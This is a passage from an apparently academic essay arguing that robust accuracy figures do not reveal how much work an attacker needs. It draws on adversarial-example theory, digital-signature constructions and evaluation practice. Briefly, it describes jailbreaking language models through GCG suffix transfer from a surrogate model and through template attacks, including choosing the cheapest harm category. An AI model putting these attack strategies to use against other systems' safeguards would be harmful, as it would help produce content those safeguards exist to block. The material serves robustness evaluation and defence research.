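Transfer moves work from the target to a substitute, or surrogate, model. The attacker makes few queries to the target and may need less computation if the surrogate is small. Ehghaghi and colleagues tested this with GCG, using Qwen3-8B as a stand-in for a closed system. The transferred suffixes succeeded on 15% of requests. Further optimisation on the surrogate stopped helping after the first few steps, so the attacker could not gain more successes by continuing it.

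The size of the saving is less clear. Ehghaghi and colleagues say that transfer takes a fraction of the original computation, but they describe the surrogate inconsistently. In their results, it has 0.5 billion parameters, and a forward pass takes a sixteenth of the operations needed on the target. In their description of the set-up, it has 8 billion, which would save nothing on each pass. Their main results also don't include a direct GCG attack on Qwen3-8B for comparison.

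### Attackers who take the easiest targets first

Some attackers need one particular input to succeed, such as a photograph of their own face. Others need only one success from many inputs, like a spammer with ten drafts of an advertisement. An attack on a whole set of inputs, in which the attacker decides how to divide the effort among them, is called a batch attack. Its first success can take much less work than the average success.

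Suppose turning ten images into adversarial examples takes 100, 300, 600, 1,000, 2,000, 4,000, 8,000, 14,000, 30,000 and 40,000 queries, an average of 10,000 per image. An attacker who knows which images are easiest needs 100 queries for the first success and 4,000 in total for five. In the notation above, *W*(0.1) is 100, *W*(0.5) is 4,000 and *W*(1) is 100,000.

The attacker doesn't have to know the order in advance. He can spend 100 queries on each image in turn, and he will have his first success after at most 1,000 queries, a tenth of the average number needed for a single image. He may need even fewer if he first attacks all ten images on a substitute model and starts with those on which the attack succeeds quickly.

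The work needed to attack a language model also depends on what the attacker wants it to produce. Ehghaghi and colleagues measured how many operations a template attack needed to succeed on half of the requests in each category of harm. For a version of Qwen3-4B with extra safety training, harassment and bullying took about five times as many operations as cybercrime. An average over all categories would therefore overstate the work faced by someone who wants help with a cyberattack. Someone who only wants to embarrass the developer can pick whichever category takes the least work.

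## Why a robust accuracy figure does not reveal attacker work

Two classifiers can both have an exact robust accuracy of 0% at the same perturbation budget, even though an attacker needs only one try to fool the first and more tries than any computer could make to fool the second.

1. Exact robust accuracy depends only on whether each test image has a misclassified point somewhere in its epsilon-ball.
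2. Attacker work depends on what it takes to find such a point.
3. Two classifiers can have misclassified points in the balls of exactly the same images, while the work of finding them differs by an enormous factor.
4. Exact robust accuracy therefore does not determine attacker work.

The first two premises follow from the definitions, and the third needs an example. Measured robust accuracy does depend on how much work went into the attack, so it needs separate treatment.

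### Two classifiers with the same exact robust accuracy

This constructed example uses classifiers that nobody would build for practical use. The base classifier gets 90% of the CIFAR-10 test photographs right. We assume it also gives the right label everywhere within an l-infinity distance of 1/255 of each photograph it gets right, so its exact robust accuracy at that budget is also 90%.

A budget of 1/255 lets the attacker move each of the 3,072 values up or down by one level. A one-level change switches a value between even and odd, so the attacker controls the parity of every value.

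Classifier A is the base classifier with a trigger added. Its designer picks 128 of the values and a random pattern of 128 parities, and publishes both. When an image matches the pattern, A returns the class with the lowest score instead of the highest. A given photograph matches by chance with probability 2^-128, so accuracy on unaltered images stays at 90%. But every epsilon-ball contains images that match. The attacker reads the pattern, changes each value that disagrees with it (64 on average) by one level, and succeeds on the first try.

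Classifier B has a trigger that is harder to find. It applies a hash function to the parities of 256 chosen values and returns the lowest-scoring class when all *k* bits of the output are zero. A hash function's output looks random, and with a good one, nobody knows a faster way to get a particular output than to try inputs until one works. About 2^(256−*k*) of the 2^256 possible parity patterns trigger B, or roughly 10^53 patterns for *k* = 80. The attacker can impose any of them on any photograph, so B's exact robust accuracy is 0%, like A's. Each try succeeds with probability 2^-*k*, so the first success takes about 2^*k* tries on average.

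| Classifier | Accuracy on unaltered images | Exact robust accuracy at 1/255 | Average tries until the first success | Time at a million tries per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 0% | 1 | Under a second |
| B, *k* = 20 | 90% | 0% | About 1 million | About 1 second |
| B, *k* = 80 | 90% | 0% | About 1.2 × 10^24 | About 38 billion years |

Gradients do not help against B, because the hash does not show whether a pattern is nearly right. A white-box attacker can at least compute the hashes without running the network, but a black-box attacker needs a query for every try, which means about a million queries even when *k* = 20.

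The table gives the work for the first success only. Since the same parity pattern works on every photograph, each later success takes one try. The designer could prevent this by also feeding the hash a coarse description of the photograph, so that a pattern found for one image would be useless for others. The figures for B hold only if the hash function has no shortcut, which nobody has proved for any hash function in use. Theorems that separate the existence of adversarial examples from the work of finding them often depend on similar assumptions.

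Testing would not reveal that A and B have the same exact robust accuracy. Carlini and colleagues advise evaluators to try at least 10,000 random perturbations per image, as a check on more elaborate attacks. Against B with *k* = 20, 10,000 tries succeed on about 1% of images, so measured robust accuracy is about 89%. With *k* = 80, the same number of tries has about a one in 10^20 chance of succeeding on any one image, and measured robust accuracy stays at 90%. Carlini and colleagues also suggest trying a few hundred thousand random samples on a hundred or so images. With 300,000 samples per image, the attack would succeed on about a quarter of the images at *k* = 20 and still on none at *k* = 80.

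The usual scoring also does not measure how easily an attacker can reuse a successful pattern. The usual procedure attacks each photograph separately, so in a test on 10,000 photographs at *k* = 20, an evaluator would find about 85 successful patterns and report a robust accuracy of 89%. Copying any one of those patterns onto the other photographs would lower the figure to 0%.

### Where the work becomes infinite

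Suppose a classifier has certificates for 60% of its test images, and adversarial examples exist for the other 40%. Its exact robust accuracy is 60%, and no amount of attacker work can lower it. The figure is the same whether finding an adversarial example for each of the remaining images takes a single gradient step or 10^24 tries.

In the notation used earlier, *W*(*p*) is the least work an attacker needs to succeed on a share *p* of the images. For this classifier, *W*(*p*) is finite up to *p* = 0.4 because an attacker who tries every point in the ball will eventually succeed. Above 0.4, it is infinite. Exact robust accuracy determines where *W* becomes infinite, but not its values before that point.

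A classifier with higher exact robust accuracy can therefore be easier to attack. This classifier has a robust accuracy of 60%. If one gradient step succeeds on each of the other 40% of photographs, an attacker who needs only one success would much rather face it than classifier B with *k* = 80, which has a robust accuracy of 0%. If the attacker must succeed on one particular photograph, the choice depends on whether that photograph has a certificate.

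A real network comes close to the certified case. The public leaderboard RobustBench lists a five-layer network that was trained to make verification feasible. Its provable robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 is 32.24%, and its accuracy under AutoAttack is 32.64%, so its true robust accuracy lies within that 0.4-point range. The network classifies 44.73% of unaltered images correctly, so AutoAttack broke about 12% of the test images. Breaking those images took at most the work that AutoAttack's limits allow, but it could have taken far less, and the amount can't be worked out from either robust accuracy figure.

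The method used to compute an exact robust accuracy can reveal more about attacker work than the figure itself. Evans presented a preliminary experiment in which a solver checked 1,000 handwritten digits at an l-infinity budget of 0.1, looking for adversarial examples that would escape the network's detector for suspicious inputs. The solver proved that 970 digits had none and found that 17 were vulnerable. The network had already misclassified the other 13. Verification took about 0.2 seconds, apparently per digit. A solver of this kind normally produces the adversarial example when it finds one, so an attacker with the same solver could probably break most of the 17 within seconds. This estimate relies on the running time, because the exact robust accuracy would be 97% however long the check took.

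### A percentage of images is not a difficulty

In an interview for Cognitive Revolution's *The Adversarial Mind*, Nicholas Carlini, who led the work on the evaluation advice above, described what 70% robust accuracy means to an attacker: "try 4 times and probably 1 of them works." Readers may instead take the figure to mean that the classifier is fairly hard to fool.

The calculation is short. If a share *a* of images withstands the attack, and the attacker tries *n* images drawn independently, the probability of at least one success is

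$$1-a^{n}$$

With *a* = 0.7 and *n* = 4, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.2401, or about 76%. At 99% robust accuracy, an attacker needs 69 images for an even chance of success, and at 99.9% the attacker needs 693. Even a very high robust accuracy only means that an attacker with plenty of images must try more of them.

The formula assumes that the attacker has several images to choose from and will accept success on any of them. An attacker who needs a particular image misclassified gains nothing by repeating the same attack on it, unless the attack or the classifier involves randomness. The formula also leaves out the work each try takes, which might be one gradient step or a million queries.

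The work per image also varies widely for a single classifier at a single budget. Evans (2018), in *Is "adversarial examples" an Adversarial Example?*, counted the iterations that a white-box attack needed to make a CIFAR-10 classifier return the class it had ranked least likely. At an l2 budget of 1.0, the attack needed 82 iterations on average, but only 3.6 for the 20 easiest images. For handwritten digits, at a budget of 3.0, the average was 566 iterations, and 174 for the 20 easiest. In a robust accuracy figure, an image misclassified after three iterations would count the same as one that took hundreds.

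An attacker can exploit this variation. In his 2019 lecture, Evans described a black-box attack on a CIFAR-10 network trained to withstand adversarial examples. The attacker first builds adversarial examples on local models, submits the most promising ones, and uses further queries only on images for which those examples fail. With 1,000 images to choose from, the attacker needed about 20 queries in total for the first 10 successes and about 830 for the first 100. Picking images at random took about 24,000 queries for 10 successes and 252,000 for 100. The network, perturbation budget and set of images were the same in both cases, so the exact robust accuracy was too.

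Evans also compared the success rates that different fields tolerate. Carlini continued the comparison in *Adversarially (non-)Robust Machine Learning*, using thresholds for calling something broken.

| Field | Attack success probability | Considered broken at |
|---|---|---|
| Cryptography | 2^-128 | 2^-127 |
| System security | 2^-32 | 2^-20 |
| Machine learning | 2^-1 | 2^0 |

A defence for a classifier can count as progress when attacks succeed half the time, and researchers call it broken only when attacks succeed essentially every time. The comparison makes a fair point about standards, but it lists probabilities of success rather than amounts of work. Evans adds that cryptographers would consider a cipher seriously broken even if the improved attack needed a very large number of ciphertexts, so the entry for ciphers also leaves out the work.

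In cryptography, a success probability is often easy to convert to work. One guess at a 128-bit key succeeds with probability 2^-128, every guess takes about the same computation, and finding the key by guessing takes about 2^127 guesses on average. The machine learning row does not allow this conversion because it gives the share of images on which a whole attack succeeds, and that attack may have taken one step or thousands. Classifier B with *k* = 80 could appear in the table at 2^-80 if a trial means one random perturbation, or at 2^0 if it means a search with no limit on work.

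### What the measured figure leaves out

Measured robust accuracy depends on how much work the attacker does. As an attack runs longer, the share of images still classified correctly can only fall, so a reported percentage is one point on a falling curve. The runs by Mądry and colleagues described earlier gave three points on such a curve for one network, after one, seven and twenty steps. If a report gives only the last percentage, without the number of steps, readers can't tell how much work the attack involved.

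Even when a paper reports the number of steps, its robust accuracy figure describes only the attack that was used. For example, *MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024) introduced a modification for trained networks and applied it to the network with the best AutoAttack result for CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 73.71% to 75.28%, which the paper presented as a new record.

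A network computes intermediate values, called features, as an image passes through its layers. MeanSparse replaces a feature with its average over the training images when the two are close, and leaves other features unchanged. The idea is that small variations around the average carry little information about the class, but an attacker can exploit them. The replacement also hinders gradient attacks. When a feature is close to its average, small changes to it don't affect the output, so the gradient through that feature is zero and doesn't show the attack how to change the image.

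Amini and colleagues acknowledge that their method, MeanSparse, masks the gradient and that this can explain the gain against white-box attacks. But they report that it also helped against black-box attacks, and that adaptive attacks lowered robust accuracy only slightly. They also found that a gradient attack took only about 2% longer to run with MeanSparse, so it barely changed the computation per step.

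RobustBench now lists 73.10% as the best known robust accuracy for the modified network, beside the 75.28% under AutoAttack. The lower figure comes from combining AutoAttack's two self-adjusting PGD attacks with backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). The combined attack runs the network unchanged on the forward pass. On the backward pass, it replaces the operation that obstructed the attack with a smooth approximation, for example by treating the operation as if it returned its input. This gives the attacker a usable direction again. The same pattern appears in two other cases, one of them on RobustBench's leaderboard for CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes.

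| Dataset and original network | Original network, best known | With MeanSparse, AutoAttack | With MeanSparse, PGD attacks with BPDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-94-16 | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| CIFAR-10, RaWideResNet-70-16 | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-70-16 | 42.66% | 44.78% | 42.25% |

In each row, an apparent gain over the original network became a small loss. This shows that an attacker could lower robust accuracy below 75.28%. It does not prove that MeanSparse makes networks less robust, because all of these figures are upper bounds and a better attack might lower the original networks' figures too. The leaderboard lists the stronger attack but not its number of steps, so we can't tell whether it used more computation than AutoAttack or just used computation more effectively.

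Another entry's accuracy fell further without any repair to the gradient. This network, which adds a stabilising component to an existing model, kept 71.28% robust accuracy under AutoAttack. RobustBench lists the best known figure as 64.20%, after evaluators also created adversarial examples on the existing model and tested them on the modified one.

The standard advice for avoiding such overestimates is to run attacks until they converge. Besides the test of doubling the steps, Carlini and colleagues recommend plotting attack success against the number of iterations and continuing until the curve levels off. They argue that few realistic attackers could run 100 iterations but not 1,000, and that evaluators should imagine an "infinitely thorough" adversary who keeps going for as long as necessary.

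This is good advice for estimating exact robust accuracy, but reporting only the final percentage leaves out how much work the attack took. A classifier that an attack defeats after five iterations gets the same figure as one that it defeats after 50,000. The plot would give an upper bound on the work at each success rate.

Convergence also does not rule out further adversarial examples. An evaluator who runs PGD on classifier B for 100 steps and then for 200 will almost certainly measure 90% robust accuracy both times, even at *k* = 20. Doubling a random search from 10,000 tries to 20,000 would raise its success rate from about 1% to about 2% at *k* = 20, which the evaluator could notice. At *k* = 80 the evaluator would see no increase, although the exact robust accuracy is 0%. Carlini and colleagues give a similar warning about random testing. If a system fails one time in a billion, a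 million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of detecting the failure.

### Two objections

A robust accuracy figure from a standard attack contains information about work, but only for that attack. AutoAttack's limits on steps and queries are public, so the 75.28% figure means that AutoAttack, working within those limits, failed on about three quarters of the images. Against classifier A, AutoAttack would use up its steps and queries and leave accuracy at about 90%, while someone who had read the published pattern would need one try per image.

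For the images that AutoAttack did break, its limits put a ceiling on the work needed, provided the reader knows the attack's settings.

A failed attack can be evidence that other attacks would fail too, especially if it has a good record on similar classifiers. On 83 of the 99 entries in RobustBench's CIFAR-10 list, the best known robust accuracy is the same as AutoAttack's figure, and on another 11 the two differ by less than 0.15 percentage points. AutoAttack's result is therefore a reasonable guess at what other known attacks would achieve against an ordinary network. It is less reliable for defences with unusual components, and the figures for some of the 83 may match only because nobody has tried a stronger attack.

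The other objection is that epsilon must tell us something about work, since a larger budget makes an attack easier. For a fixed classifier, type of access and set of images, this is nearly right:

$$W_{\varepsilon'}(p)\le W_{\varepsilon}(p)\quad\text{whenever }\varepsilon'\ge\varepsilon$$

The subscript on *W* is the perturbation budget, and the inequality holds because the larger ball contains the smaller one. Carlini and colleagues use a related fact to check attacks. If an attack's success rate falls as the budget grows, they conclude that the attack is probably flawed.

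The inequality gives the direction in which work changes as the budget grows, but not the size of the change. Suppose that the base classifier in the constructed example withstands changes of up to three levels per value, but falls to 100 steps of PGD once four levels are allowed. At a budget of 1/255, the first success against B with *k* = 80 takes about 10^24 tries. Budgets of 2/255 and 3/255 don't reduce this number, because the attacker can already set every parity at 1/255. At 4/255, the attacker can ignore the parities and attack the base classifier directly, and the work drops to 100 gradient steps. Against A, the work is one try at all four budgets, so knowing that the budget rose from 3/255 to 4/255 isn't enough to predict how much the work changes.

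A particular attack can take more work as the perturbation budget, epsilon, grows. Carlini and colleagues note that the number of iterations an attack needs to converge is generally proportional to the distortion allowed, because crossing a larger ball takes more steps of a fixed size. The minimum work needed to find an adversarial example has not risen, since the attacker could have stopped at the first one.

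The inequality also cannot be used to compare two classifiers. If one network is 60% robust at 4/255 and another is 60% robust at 8/255, the second withstands a larger range of changes on the same share of images, but it may still take less work to attack on the images where it fails.

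## When adversarial examples exist but are hard to find

The designer of classifier B deliberately hid its adversarial examples behind a hash function. Theorists have asked whether a classifier's own weaknesses can also produce adversarial examples that are hard to find, and what assumptions are needed to prove it. Finding an adversarial example would require forging a digital signature in some learning problems, while in others an attack provably succeeds in a modest amount of time.

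### Learning, certifying and attacking

Papers on this subject use the word "hard" for three different tasks.

| Task | Who faces it | What may happen if it is hard |
|---|---|---|
| Learning a robust classifier | The developer | The developer ends up with a vulnerable classifier although a robust one exists |
| Certifying a classifier | The evaluator | A robust classifier remains without a proof |
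| Attacking a classifier | The attacker | Adversarial examples exist but nobody can find them |

Attacker work includes the difficulty of attacking a classifier but not the difficulty of training a robust one. Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn studied the training problem in *Adversarial examples from computational constraints* (2018). According to the summary in Mahloujifar and Mahmoody's *Can Adversarially Robust Learning Leverage Computational Hardness?* (2018), for a broad range of problems, if a robust classifier exists, a polynomial number of training examples contains enough information to identify one. Finding it may still be infeasible for algorithms that learn from averages over the data, as most practical ones do. In *On the Hardness of Robust Classification* (2019), Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues gave a simpler proof that robust learning can be infeasible, assuming only that some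 ordinary learning problems are infeasible.

Gourdeau and colleagues also describe a case in which more computation can't help the developer. Suppose the correct label is either the first bit of the input or the second, and the two bits match in every training example. The developer can't tell which rule is right. If an attacker flips one of the two bits, the rules give different labels, so the rule the developer picked may be wrong. Robust learning is impossible here, but the attack takes only one bit flip, so a problem that is hard to learn robustly can still be easy to attack.

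Certifying and attacking are closely related, because a method that always determines whether the epsilon-ball contains a misclassified point does both. Finding the exact answer is often NP-hard, but an approximate answer can be computed efficiently. Awasthi, Dutta and Vijayaraghavan (2019), in *On Robustness to Adversarial Examples and Polynomial Optimization*, studied classifiers that return the sign of a polynomial of the input. For polynomials of degree one or two, their efficient algorithm either finds an adversarial example within *γε* of the input or proves that there is none within *ε*.

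For degree one, *γ* is 1, so the answer is exact. For degree two, *γ* grows in proportion to the square root of the logarithm of the number of input values. With 3,072 values, that square root is just under 3, although the theorem doesn't specify the constant factor. An attacker who can't find an adversarial example at the permitted budget may therefore find one quickly at a budget a few times larger.

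### A gap built from digital signatures

Garg, Jha and colleagues (2019) proved in *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness* that the computational difficulty of attacking a classifier can protect it. They describe this as the first such proof. They define risk through a game, as cryptographers do.

1. A challenger trains a classifier *h* and draws a fresh input *x* with its correct label *y*.
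2. The attacker receives both, may query *h* and draw more examples from the data, and returns an input *x′*.
3. The attacker wins if *x′* lies within the perturbation budget and *h* gives it a wrong label. The classifier may also reject an altered input as suspicious, in which case the attacker loses. If the attacker returns *x* unchanged, any answer other than *y* counts as a win, including a rejection.

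The risk is the highest probability of winning that any permitted attacker can achieve:

$$R(\varepsilon,s)=\sup_{A\ \text{of size at most}\ s}\Pr[A\ \text{wins}]$$

The size *s* measures how much computation the attacker may use. If *s* is unlimited and the classifier never rejects an input, this risk is one minus exact robust accuracy, taken over all possible inputs instead of a test set. Garg and colleagues call a classifier computationally robust if the risk stays low for every attacker whose size is polynomial in *n*, the size of the problem.

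The construction starts from any classifier that has a low ordinary error, say 5%, but can be fooled by small changes to its input. It uses digital signatures, which only the holder of a private signing key can feasibly produce but anyone with the matching public key can check. In the new learning problem, each input consists of the original input *x*, a signature of *x*, and the public key. The process that generates the data draws a new pair of keys for every input and leaves the signing key out. It stores the public key in an error-correcting code, so the key can be recovered even after an attacker has changed a certain fraction of the encoded bits.

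The new classifier recovers the key and checks the signature. It returns the original classifier's label for *x* if the signature is valid and rejects the input otherwise. The attacker has three options.

- **Change only *x*.** The signature no longer matches, and the classifier rejects the input.
- **Change *x* and substitute a new key.** The attacker could then sign the altered input, but replacing the key takes more changes than the budget allows.
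- **Change *x* and forge a signature under the old key.** This fits within the budget, because the signature is short, but it requires breaking the signature scheme.

Suppose, for illustration, that changing 20 bits is enough to fool the original classifier, that the signature has 400 bits, and that the code takes up 10,000 bits and tolerates 1,000 changes. With a budget of 1,000 bits, an attacker with unlimited computation can change those 20 bits and try up to 2^400 signatures until one is valid, altering at most 420 bits. An attacker with realistic resources can do no better than wait for the 5% of inputs that the classifier already gets wrong. Seeing the classifier's full source code doesn't help, because it contains no secret.

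At a budget of 10,420 bits the protection disappears, because the attacker can generate a key pair, sign the altered input and overwrite everything in a fraction of a second on an ordinary computer.

The theorem shows in general that the new classifier's risk against polynomial-size attackers exceeds the original's ordinary error by at most a negligible amount, meaning one that shrinks faster than 1 over any fixed power of *n*. Its risk against unlimited attackers is at least as high as the original classifier's risk under small changes, provided the budget also covers the length of the signature.

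Signature schemes require one-way functions, which are easy to compute but infeasible to invert. Garg and colleagues need signatures far shorter than the rest of the input, so that an attacker with unlimited computation can rewrite one within a small perturbation budget. They therefore assume that some one-way functions take exponential time to invert. This is a stronger assumption than that one-way functions exist, and nobody has proved either.

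A classifier that reads traffic signs can't refuse to answer, so Garg and colleagues give a second construction without rejection. Each input contains many copies of one string, which is a valid signature of the rest of the input if the label is 1 and an invalid one if the label is 0. The classifier returns 1 if any copy is valid. To change the output from 1 to 0, an attacker would have to corrupt every copy, which exceeds the perturbation budget. Changing it from 0 to 1 takes only one valid signature, which a computationally unlimited attacker can find by search but a limited one would have to forge. Half the inputs have label 0, so the risk is 1/2 against unlimited attackers and practically zero against polynomial-size ones.

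### How artificial the problem is

Photographs do not come with signatures of their contents. Even if they did, the first construction would reject any photograph compressed or cropped after signing, because the signature covers every bit. This construction protects the classifier by authenticating the input, and the classifier itself is as easy to fool as before. In the second construction, the label only indicates whether a signature is valid.

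Garg and colleagues anticipate the objection that their example is ad hoc. They reply that a large gap between computationally limited and unlimited attackers could also arise in more natural problems, because there are exponentially many ways to alter a high-dimensional input. But a large search space doesn't by itself make the search hard. The epsilon-ball around a photograph is enormous, yet PGD often succeeds within 100 steps because it has a gradient to follow. A nearly valid signature, like a nearly right pattern for classifier B, doesn't show the attacker how to get closer.

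They also prove a converse. Suppose efficient algorithms can generate the data and check the distance, and an efficient learning algorithm produces classifiers with a noticeable gap between the two risks. Then some problems in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check, must be hard on average.

The proof represents each attack as a logical formula whose solutions are exactly the adversarial examples within the budget. If unlimited attackers win with probability 0.9 and efficient attackers win with probability at most 0.1, then at least 90% of these formulas have solutions, but efficient attackers solve at most 10% of them. Combining many formulas into one widens this gap until nearly every combined formula has a solution, but no efficient algorithm finds one with more than negligible probability.

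Hard puzzles alone are not enough for cryptography, which requires a way to generate a puzzle together with its solution. Garg and colleagues leave open whether a gap of this kind would also yield one-way functions.

### Attacks that provably take little work

In 2018, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody proved that, for a broad class of problems, limits on an attacker's computation cannot protect classifiers. Their attack relies on concentration of measure, a property of high-dimensional spaces. If a set of points has more than a tiny probability, almost every other point is close to it.

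Suppose a classifier takes 10,000 tosses of a fair coin as input and errs on exactly the sequences with at least 5,064 heads, which are about 10% of all sequences. About 99% of sequences have at least 4,884 heads, so an attacker can turn any of these into an error by changing at most 180 tosses, under 2% of the input.

The attacker in this example knows which direction leads to an error, but Mahloujifar and Mahmoody's attack works for an error set of any shape. It goes through the input one value at a time and estimates the probability of ending in an error if the remaining values were drawn at random. It changes the current value only if another choice would raise that probability by at least a set threshold, or if keeping the original would lower it by that much. With a threshold of about 1/√*n* for an input of *n* values, the attack makes on the order of √*n* changes, since a probability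 can't keep rising in steps of that size for long.

If the classifier's ordinary error is at least *μ* and the attack may fail on a share *δ* of inputs, the average number of changed values is at most

$$\frac{2}{\mu}\sqrt{n\,\ln(2/\delta)}$$

and the running time is polynomial in *n*, 1/*μ* and 1/*δ*. The guarantee has four conditions.

- The values in an input must be statistically independent of each other.
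- The budget must limit how many values change, not how far each one moves.
- The classifier must already make some errors.
- The attacker must be able to query the classifier and the correct labels, and to draw fresh inputs.

Photographs fail the first condition because neighbouring pixels resemble each other, and a budget of 8/255 fails the second. The guarantee is also weak for images as small as CIFAR-10's. With 3,072 values, an ordinary error of 10% and success on 99% of inputs, the upper bound is about 2,550 changed values, or 83% of the image. With a million values, it is about 46,000, or under 5%. An actual attack might need fewer changes than these bounds.

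Etesami, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2019), in *Computational Concentration of Measure*, improved the bound to the order of √(*n* ln(1/*μδ*)), which is optimal up to a constant factor. A small ordinary error now adds far fewer changes, because the bound depends on that error only logarithmically. An attack that fixes all its queries in advance needs exponentially many on average, and so does one that queries only inputs close enough to count as a valid result. An efficient attacker therefore has to query inputs outside the permitted ball.

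These attacks do not contradict the signature construction, although both measure a perturbation by the number of values changed. A signature depends on the input being signed, so the parts of a signed input aren't independent.

### Why worst-case hardness says little about a trained network

*Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification* (Marro and Lombardi, 2023) compares the attacker's task with the developer's for ReLU networks, a common type whose only non-linear operation replaces negative numbers with zero. Deciding whether an input has an adversarial example within a given distance is NP-complete, so an efficient algorithm for doing this on every ReLU network could be used to solve every problem in NP efficiently. Proving that no such example exists is the complementary problem and is equally hard.

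Making a network robust is harder than attacking it, even on a single input. The attacker must determine whether any point in the ball changes the label, while the developer must determine whether some setting of the weights keeps the label the same at every point in the ball. The developer's problem belongs to a class that theorists believe would remain hard even for a computer that could solve any NP problem in one step. Marro and Lombardi suggest that this asymmetry helps explain why attackers so often break new defences.

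NP-completeness only rules out an efficient attack that works on every network, and only if P and NP differ. The proof builds networks that compute logical formulas, so that finding an adversarial example means solving the formula. Marro and Lombardi acknowledge that they chose these networks without regard to how likely they are in practice. One gradient step might be enough to fool a network trained on photographs. Attackers also don't always need a complete answer. The spammers described earlier get past a filter without solving the NP-hard problem of finding which words can affect it.

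Marro and Lombardi's measurements suggest that small trained networks are easy to attack. For networks trained on handwritten digits and on CIFAR-10, they computed the exact distance from an input to the nearest point the network labels differently, then ran seven standard attacks and kept the best result. On average, that result overestimated the true distance by 2.04% to 4.65%. An attacker using all seven would therefore typically need a perturbation budget only a few per cent larger than the minimum needed to change the label. The comparison did not include large networks.

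### Lower bounds on queries

An attacker without access to the model is limited by information as well as computing power, and theorists can prove limits on information without assuming anything about NP. *Query Complexity of Adversarial Attacks* (Głuch and Urbanke, 2020) considers an attacker with unlimited computation who knows the task and the learning algorithm but not the training examples. The question is how many yes-or-no queries this attacker needs before it can fool the classifier on half of the inputs that an attacker with full knowledge could exploit.

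After *q* queries, the attacker has seen one of at most 2^*q* sequences of answers, and so chooses among at most 2^*q* plans for altering inputs. Suppose no single plan works against more than a share *P* of the classifiers that training might have produced. To succeed with probability at least 1 − *κ*, the attacker needs 2^*q* × *P* to be at least 1 − *κ*, which gives

$$q\ \ge\ \log_2\frac{1-\kappa}{P}$$

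If each attack plan works against at most one classifier in 2^100, the attacker needs at least about 100 queries. This minimum is high when the classifier's errors depend heavily on chance details of training.

Głuch and Urbanke apply this to a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each input the label of the closest training example. Their data lie on two parallel line segments, one for each class. The boundary between the classes depends at each point on the positions of nearby training examples, so an attacker who learns it in one region learns little about the others. The number of queries must therefore grow at least in proportion to the number of training examples. For a simple neural network on another synthetic task, the lower bound on queries grows with the number of input values.

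These results are lower bounds on attacker work, unlike the results of experiments, but the bounds are modest. They grow in proportion to the number of input values, which is far slower than the exponential growth that protects a digital signature. They also apply to a plan that works on half of the vulnerable inputs, so fooling the classifier on one photograph could take fewer queries. If the attacker knows the training set and the learning algorithm uses no randomness, the bound drops to zero, because the attacker can reproduce the classifier without querying it.

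### Detection and the defender's own computation

The first signature construction rejects altered inputs instead of labelling them correctly. According to *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?* (Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss, 2025), Florian Tramèr showed in 2022 that the two tasks are equally hard for bounded perturbations if one disregards computation.

A robust detector can be turned into a robust classifier. Suppose a classifier with a detector accepts every original input and labels it correctly, and rejects any point within *ε* of an original input that it would mislabel. Given an input that an attacker has moved by at most *ε*/2, the defender searches everything within *ε*/2 of it for a point that the detector accepts, and uses that point's label. The search can always succeed because the original input is in range. Any other accepted point in that range is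 within *ε* of the original, so its label is also correct. The resulting classifier never needs to reject an input, but it is guaranteed to be robust only to perturbations of up to *ε*/2, and it requires an enormous search for every input.

The argument fails for the signature construction. Wrongly labelled points with valid signatures exist within the budget, and an exhaustive search could find one, so the detector is reliable only because nobody can carry out that search.

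Marro and Lombardi describe another defence that runs when the classifier is used. It attacks each incoming input and reports whether any input within *ε* of it gets a different label. If the attack is exact, the check detects every change of up to *ε* that alters the label, but this exact check is NP-hard in the worst case.

Gluch and colleagues compare the computing power of the attacker and the defender. Their attacker may submit any input, with no epsilon-ball limit, but must not look different from ordinary users. They prove that every classification task that is not too hard to learn has a single attack of size about *S* that fools every defender of size well below √*S*, a defence of size about *S* that holds against every attacker of size well below √*S*, or both.

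The guaranteed defence takes far more computation than the attacks it stops. If we ignore constant factors and treat size as a count of operations, a defender who uses 10^24 operations is protected only against attackers who use well under 10^12. A single step of GCG in the earlier example takes about 2 × 10^14 operations, which is already more than the guarantee covers. Better defences may exist for particular tasks, but they don't follow from this theorem.

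For tasks with many valid answers, such as generating text, Gluch and colleagues construct a case in which neither the universal attack nor the fixed defence exists when the gap is slightly less than quadratic. Under several cryptographic assumptions, a defender who uses extra computation after seeing the input can still withstand attacks in this case. They note that this defender does not build on the trained model, so the proof does not apply to a chatbot that simply reasons for longer.

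Cryptography can also help the attacker. In another example, each natural input contains a public encryption key, a bit, and an encryption of the same bit. The correct label is the encrypted bit, so a classifier can read the unencrypted one and always be right. The attacker performs just one encryption, on a random bit, and places an unrelated random bit beside the result. Any efficient classifier is then right only about half the time, because it can't tell whether the two bits match without breaking the encryption.

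### From constructed problems to deployed classifiers

Nobody has proved that a classifier in ordinary use has a gap like the one in the signature construction, and Garg and colleagues list image classification as an open problem. An unconditional proof against attackers with full access would settle a major open problem in mathematics by showing that P and NP differ. If P equalled NP, such attackers could efficiently find adversarial examples whenever they exist.

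Cryptographers use reductions as evidence that a scheme is hard to break. They show that anyone who breaks it could also solve a problem that is widely believed to be hard. The signature construction has such a proof because its inputs contain signatures. Nobody has shown that finding adversarial examples for a network that classifies photographs of frogs and ships would solve such a problem.

Most of these theorems also describe how work grows as a problem gets larger, but a deployed network has a fixed size. A polynomial-time attack on that network could take a hundred gradient steps, or it could take more computation than any attacker has.

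## Whether making attacks more expensive counts as robustness

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, consider a new defence that makes an attack take ten seconds per image instead of one but removes no adversarial examples. They conclude that robustness "has not increased". Ehghaghi and colleagues draw nearly the opposite conclusion from an example with the same factor of ten. They imagine asking two language models for a defamatory article. One complies immediately, and the other only on the tenth attempt. The attack success rate after ten attempts is 100% for both, and they object that this figure does not reflect how much more work the second model may take to exploit.

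If robustness means exact robust accuracy, Athalye and colleagues are right by definition, because making adversarial examples slower to find doesn't change whether they exist. This definition doesn't settle whether the attacker's extra work protects anyone, or whether that extra work lasts.

### What each side claims

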